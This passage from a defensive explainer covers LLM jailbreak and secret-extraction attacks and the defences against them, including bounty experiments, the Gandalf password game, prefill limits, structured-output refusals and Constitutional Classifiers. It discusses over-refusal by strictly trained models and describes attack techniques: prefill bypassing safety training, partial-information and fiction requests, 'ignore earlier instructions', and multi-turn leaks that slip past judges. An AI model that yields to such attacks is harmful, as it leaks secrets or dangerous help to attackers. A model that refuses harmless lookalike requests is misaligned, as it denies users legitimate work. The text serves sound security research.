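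OpenAI does test whether models resist persistent jailbreak attempts. Its attackers question the model over several turns and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. Of the tests in the card, this one comes closest to simulating a persistent user. But it measures harmful assistance, which does not include revealing a developer's password.

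All of these results come from OpenAI's cards and describe particular versions of its models, and a trained refusal can almost disappear from one model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the next model rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biological screening when OpenAI switched off its separate classifiers. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved this way. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users were probably never exposed.

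### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to scores like these is that a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) makes this case. A defender has to commit to a defence, which the attacker can then study. The paper found that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

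Guo and colleagues' own experiments support them. Before the new training, GPT-5 Mini resisted 98% to 99% of the fixed Gandalf attacks. The researchers then hired 127 remote workers to attack it by hand on 19 kinds of task, and let them refine their attempts. They offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task, split among the workers who succeeded. The table shows the workers' results.

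| Target | Attempts per assignment | Assignments that succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second model checking replies | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Part of the gap between 1% and 36.2% arises because the Gandalf attacks cover only passwords, while the workers had a wider range of tasks. Even so, a 99% score on a fixed list of attacks clearly did not predict what motivated people could do with about 30 attempts. The workers were not specialists. About half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and their backgrounds varied widely.

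The table also provides the best answer to the objection, because it shows that the training cut the workers' success by about two-thirds even though they tried harder. The training therefore did more than teach the model to recognise a list. The same model had scored 100% on a fixed internal test of injections against agents, but that result alone would have been much weaker evidence.

An automated attacker eventually had more success. Guo and colleagues took a version of GPT-5 with its safety training removed and rewarded it for breaking the newly trained model, which they kept unchanged. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. Adding the second model as a check slowed the attacker down. OpenAI has since trained its models against increasingly strong attackers, such as GPT‑Red, and this seems to be working. It doesn't prove that the models are safe, and OpenAI hasn't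 claimed that it does. Damianakis and Psounis list the company among those who have said publicly that prompt injection can be contained but not solved.

### Refusing too much

Critics of stricter training worry that it will make models refuse harmless requests. A model can get a perfect score for keeping secrets by refusing everything that mentions a password, but it would then be useless to a teacher running a spelling quiz with a hidden word.

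To address this worry, Guo and colleagues built a set of training tasks that look forbidden but aren't. For example, the trusted instruction includes a password and a note that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses. They then left these tasks out of training to test their effect.

| Training tasks | Respecting the ranking | Avoiding false refusals | Helpfulness on safety-related requests |
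|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless lookalikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

The model trained without the lookalikes was slightly more robust but much less useful, so comparing robustness alone would have favored the worse model. This is good evidence that stricter training causes false refusals and that adding lookalikes, which take little effort to produce, can prevent most of them.

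OpenAI reports similar checks for its larger models, and found that training on GPT‑Red's attacks did not reduce normal capabilities or performance on tests for false refusals. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more widely for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so that other users get fewer unnecessary refusals. Its published summaries do not give separate false-refusal rates for quizzes, role-play or labelling tasks, which are the uses most likely to suffer if a model learns to treat a fixed format or a persona as a warning sign.

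### The same decision in every format

Priming exploits the fact that a model may refuse a question in one form and answer it in another, and none of these methods trains directly against that. Damianakis and Psounis list a type of defence for each of their six classes of attack. For scenario framing, they name "frame-invariant training", which trains the model to make the same decision inside a story or game as outside it. For output coercion, they name output classifiers, limits on prefill, and checks that a reply fits its schema, all of which work outside the model.

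Training a model to make the same decision across formats would not be hard to set up. A developer could pose one request as an open question, a true-or-false question and a multiple-choice question, and reward the model for protecting the same information each time. The grader would need to read the question along with the answer. The training would also need plenty of harmless questions in the same formats, because a model that learned to decline every chemistry question with a one-letter answer could no longer help mark a chemistry exam.

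## What can the builder of an application do?

The safest option for the builder of an application is to keep the secret out of the model's reach, because a model cannot disclose what it never received. If the model needs the restricted content for its task, or learned it in training, the builder can control the form of the replies and inspect incoming and outgoing messages, but these measures depend more on a model working as intended.

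### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises builders not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Passwords, access keys and lists of permissions belong in systems the model does not directly access.

In the shop example, the checkout software can store the discount code and compare it with whatever the customer types, so the chatbot never needs it. If the chatbot has to hand out codes to some customers, ordinary software can check the customer's account and issue a single-use code. The model then receives only a code that this customer is allowed to have, and no format or role can make it reveal another. The checkout still has to limit the number of wrong guesses, since those don't pass through the model.

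OWASP argues that the real problem is relying on the system prompt to enforce security rules, not the leak itself. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a transfer limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who learns the figure gains very little if the bank's own software enforces the limit, but if only the prompt enforces it, a customer who gets the model to ignore its instructions can transfer more. Access checks need to give the same result every time and leave a record, and language models do not do this reliably. OWASP also recommends splitting work that needs different levels of access between separate agents, each with as little access as possible.

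Attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application and watching how it responds, even if the exact wording is kept private.

The builder can't always keep the secret from the model. A quiz host needs the answer to give good hints, and a tutor needs the solution to mark a student's work. Memorised text and dangerous knowledge are in the model's weights, which a builder who rents the model cannot edit. For that content, the builder has to choose a well-trained model and rely on the other measures.

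### Leaving room to decline

A format set by the builder's own software can suppress refusals, as an attacker's instruction can, because constrained decoding discards every reply that does not fit. Two large providers have made an exception for safety. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the response is labeled as a refusal. The format also applies only to the final answer, so the model can still reason freely beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate value that signals a refusal, and the company's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, still lists detectable refusals as a benefit.

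These exceptions don't cover a shop's discount code, because it is not a safety matter. A developer who ran into this limit posted a feature request on OpenAI's forum, *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, asking for the model to decline for other reasons too, such as when an image has nothing to see in it.

Builders can add an explicit option to refuse, for example a status field that must be either "answered" or "declined". Such an option helped several models in the multiple-choice experiments by Chen and colleagues. Putting this field first in the schema and making it required should also help, although Anthropic's documentation gives no measurements. Anthropic's software writes required fields first, in the order of the schema, so the model commits to answering or declining before it writes the answer.

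The application also has to recognise refusals. Anthropic returns them with the status code of a successful request, and the text may not be valid JSON. A program that only tries to read the JSON will treat the refusal as a formatting error, and if it retries automatically, the attacker gets extra attempts.

Only the builder's code should set the schema. An application that accepts a schema, a system prompt or earlier assistant messages from its users gives attackers more control than a chat window would. Fixing the schema does not stop a user from telling the model what format to use, because a text field can hold either "true" or a paragraph. Anthropic's schemas cannot set a minimum length for text, so a builder who wanted to ban one-word answers would have to check the length separately. This would achieve little, since a full sentence can reveal the same fact.

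### Limits on prefill and forced calls

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling the first words of a reply to enforce formats and keep the model in character during role-play. Anthropic's later *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that prefilling now returns an error and tells developers to use system prompt instructions instead.

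In 2026, Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, tested 11 models and found that every one that accepted prefill was at least partly vulnerable to it. Kien Do reports that OpenAI's own interface and Amazon's Bedrock service block prefill, while Google's Vertex AI allows it for some models. The evidence for OpenAI is a forum post in which one of its engineers wrote that prefill gets around some of the company's safety training. In the same tests, Microsoft's Azure service accepted prefill for OpenAI's models, so a builder has to check both the model and the service.

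Builders who run open-weight models themselves have the most to do, because common server programs such as Ollama and vLLM accept prefill by default. They can block it with ordinary code that rejects any request whose last message comes from the assistant. This check does not catch forged assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so the application should also store the conversation on its own server and accept only the newest message from the user.

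Anthropic has also removed a setting that forced the model to call a particular tool. Claude Fable 5 allowed it, but Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists it as unsupported from version 5.1 on. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to different models, explains that a forced call would skip the model's reasoning. Nobody presented the change as a security measure, but it removes one way to make a model act before it has considered the request.

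Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed prompt instructions to answer without reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, such instructions did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. An attacker who bans reasoning to get a quick one-word answer should therefore have less success against Fable 5.2 if the builder keeps the effort setting at medium or above.

### The Gandalf experiment

If the model must have access to the restricted content, the builder can inspect messages and replies. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this in a randomised version of Gandalf, the password game run by the security company Lakera. In October and early November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The game gave each player one of three OpenAI models at random (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications: an open chatbot, a chatbot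 that could discuss only wizards, or a tool that summarised text. Current models are much harder to trick, so the comparisons between defences are more useful than the absolute rates.

Players first faced a model with no defence, and then one with a short instruction to protect the password. Those who got through met three stronger defences in random order:

- In the open chatbot, a keyword check blocked any reply containing the password and any message containing "password" or "secret".
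- A second model, acting as judge, read the player's message and the reply and decided whether to block the reply.
- A longer instruction described the tricks that players might try.

The last level combined all three.

Pfister and colleagues built the experiment around a threat model that keeps attackers and honest users apart. It counts whole sessions rather than single messages, because an attacker learns from each reply and tries again. Security and usability each have a measure:

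attacker failure rate = (attacker sessions that never get the password) / (all attacker sessions)

session completion rate = (honest sessions with nothing blocked) / (all honest sessions)

The builder then chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defence with the highest value of

V = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate

The best defence is to block everything when λ = 0, because only security counts, and to block nothing when λ = 1.

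The researchers measured how much each defence inconvenienced honest users by sending it 1,000 ordinary chatbot requests and 60 harmless requests that they had written to look suspicious, such as a request to spell a treasure-hunt clue backwards. The table gives the results for GPT-4 as an open chatbot.

| Defence | Attacker sessions that failed | Ordinary requests blocked | Suspicious-looking requests blocked |
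|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short instruction and keyword check | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short instruction and judge | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The keyword check stopped about as many attackers as the judge but blocked about seven times as many honest requests. Only players who had already beaten all three separate defences could reach the combined defence, which is why it appears weaker than the long instruction alone.

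The table is a poor guide to whether instructions work better than judges in general. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the long instruction than into the judge. They also used the same model as chatbot and judge, so a trick that worked on one was likely to work on the other.

GPT-4's replies were typically about 15% shorter with the long instruction than with no defence, compared with about 2% for the short instruction. Blocking rates don't measure this effect. Length is a crude measure of quality, but the difference suggests that a defensive prompt can make answers worse even for users who never get a refusal.

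### Combining defences and ending sessions

Pfister and colleagues also took the last prompt from each session with the two chatbots, removed the easiest attacks, and sent the rest to each of the three stronger defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were stopped by all three. The defences therefore caught largely different attacks, which is a good reason to combine them.

How a builder should combine the three defences depends on how much false alarms matter. Blocking a message if any defence flagged it stopped 87% of these attacks, but also 38% of the suspicious-looking honest requests. Blocking a message only if all three flagged it stopped about 15% of the attacks and about 1% of the honest requests. With λ at 0.5, the first rule scored 0.75, the second scored 0.57, and the best possible rule scored 0.79.

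Of the players who reached the combined level, 2.9% beat it in the open chatbot, 6.3% in the summariser and 6.4% in the wizard chatbot. These figures probably overstate the level's strength, because they seem to include players who reached it and then stopped playing. In the sessions recorded at that level, attackers failed 58% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and application.

Some attacks got past all three defences, but most of the attackers behind them had been flagged earlier in the same session. Pfister and colleagues replayed those sessions and found that ending a session after three flags, which takes only a simple counter, would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

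The cost again falls on honest users. If each of their L requests has a chance p of causing a false alarm, and the session ends at the T-th flag, the chance that a session survives is

Σ C(L, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to T − 1

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the L requests. Take a session of ten requests, a limit of three flags, and the rates for the combined defence in the table. With ordinary requests, the application would cut off fewer than one session in 1,000. If all ten requests looked suspicious, as they might for someone who teaches cryptography, it would cut off about half. A builder should therefore measure false alarms on requests from the application's own users before choosing a limit.

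A narrower application was also harder to attack. With GPT-4, players solved 1.73 levels on average in the open chatbot, 1.37 in the wizard chatbot and 1.28 in the summariser. Narrowing the task might also help protect knowledge learned in training, but the experiment tested only passwords.

### How format and role attacks fared

Pfister and colleagues used software to sort the attacks into nine overlapping categories. The closest to a forced format or an assigned role are requests for part of the password or a hint, for an altered version of the password, and for a poem or story, though none is an exact match. The researchers then estimated how often each kind of attack would succeed against the same mix of models and defences.

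In the two chatbots, the most successful requests included those that asked for partial information, asked for fiction, or avoided naming the password directly. Orders to ignore earlier instructions succeeded only about 20% of the time in the open chatbot, but about 50% of the time in the summariser, where an attacker first has to get the model to treat the text as an instruction.

This is reasonable evidence that indirect requests work better than direct ones in a chat, but it does not isolate the effect of priming. Players chose their own attacks, and the estimates do not correct for skill, so some categories may look effective because better players preferred them.

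Partial requests worked especially well against the judge, which had to make a yes-or-no decision. A judge checking for the whole password can let through a rhyme or a single letter, and the player can work out the rest.

The long instruction for the wizard chatbot included examples of declining some of these attacks: a yes-or-no question about the password, a request for its first letter, and a guessing game. With GPT-4, 91% of attacker sessions failed against this instruction, compared with 52% against the short one. With GPT-3.5, the rates were 58% and 34%. The examples were only part of the long instruction, so they may not explain the whole difference, but they take little effort to write.

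### Trained classifiers

A judge like Gandalf's is a general-purpose model with written instructions. A builder can also train a model specifically to recognise forbidden exchanges. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the user's message, and another read only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

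Attackers got past a classifier that read only the reply by having the model answer in terms that looked innocent to anyone who had not read the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message and then checks the reply in context as the model writes it. This made a separate check of the reply unnecessary.

It also cost more to run, so they added a cheaper first stage. In the final version, this is a probe, a small calculation on the activations that the protected model has already produced. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

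final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about dangerous weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious failure if more than five of the eight answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, as measured by a fixed scoring scheme.

| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard |
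|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newer systems clearly cost less, but it is less certain that they are more robust, because there were so few failures that chance could explain much of the difference between any two rows. The three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design, so reading the whole exchange probably helps. But the protected models also differed, and the researchers changed the questions and bounties partway through.

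Most of the fall in refusals that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic, did not come from the new design. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. These rates also include refusals of any real attacks in the traffic, so they don't measure false alarms alone.

In about 1,700 hours of work, no tester found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found such methods against the version with two exchange classifiers, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

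Most builders cannot copy this design in full, because a probe needs access to the model's activations. Claude Fable 5.2 has its own safety classifiers, but a shop that wants to protect its discount code needs a separate check.

A builder should choose a judge that differs from the model it is checking. Gandalf's judge shared the chatbot's weaknesses. The probe and the Haiku classifier made errors that were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, and they worked better as a pair.

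### Inspecting a one-word reply

A forced format leaves very little to inspect in the reply, so a classifier that reads only the reply cannot distinguish a leaked fact from an answer in a school quiz. A keyword check on the user's message misses any message that contains none of the expected words, such as a question about "the thing you were told to keep quiet".

A judge that reads the message and the reply together can connect a reply of "true" with a question about the first letter of a code. It also needs instructions to treat a partial answer as a leak. The judge in Gandalf's open chatbot checked whether the reply gave away the password, which a single "true" almost never does.

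A judge that receives only the latest message and reply, as Gandalf's did, may miss an attack spread over several messages. If a user asks about the first letter of a code and then writes "And the next one?", the second message means nothing by itself. The judge needs the whole conversation to interpret that question and to detect that a series of small answers adds up to the code.

The classifier results are weak evidence about this kind of leak. *Constitutional Classifiers* judged answers by how many expected topics they covered and whether they offered technical depth and practical steps, so a single letter would hardly ever count as a success. The probe in the newer system was trained with its score averaged over 16 tokens, so that it flags harm only when the signs persist. A one-word reply adds almost nothing to that average, so the system would probably have to detect the attack from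 the question.

The builder can tell the judge which subject to protect without giving it the secret. If the judge blocks every question on that subject, an attacker can't use the blocks to confirm a guess.

Session limits should count every question about the protected subject, and keep the count per customer rather than per chat. Gandalf's rule counted only messages that a defence had flagged, so unflagged true-or-false questions would not have counted.
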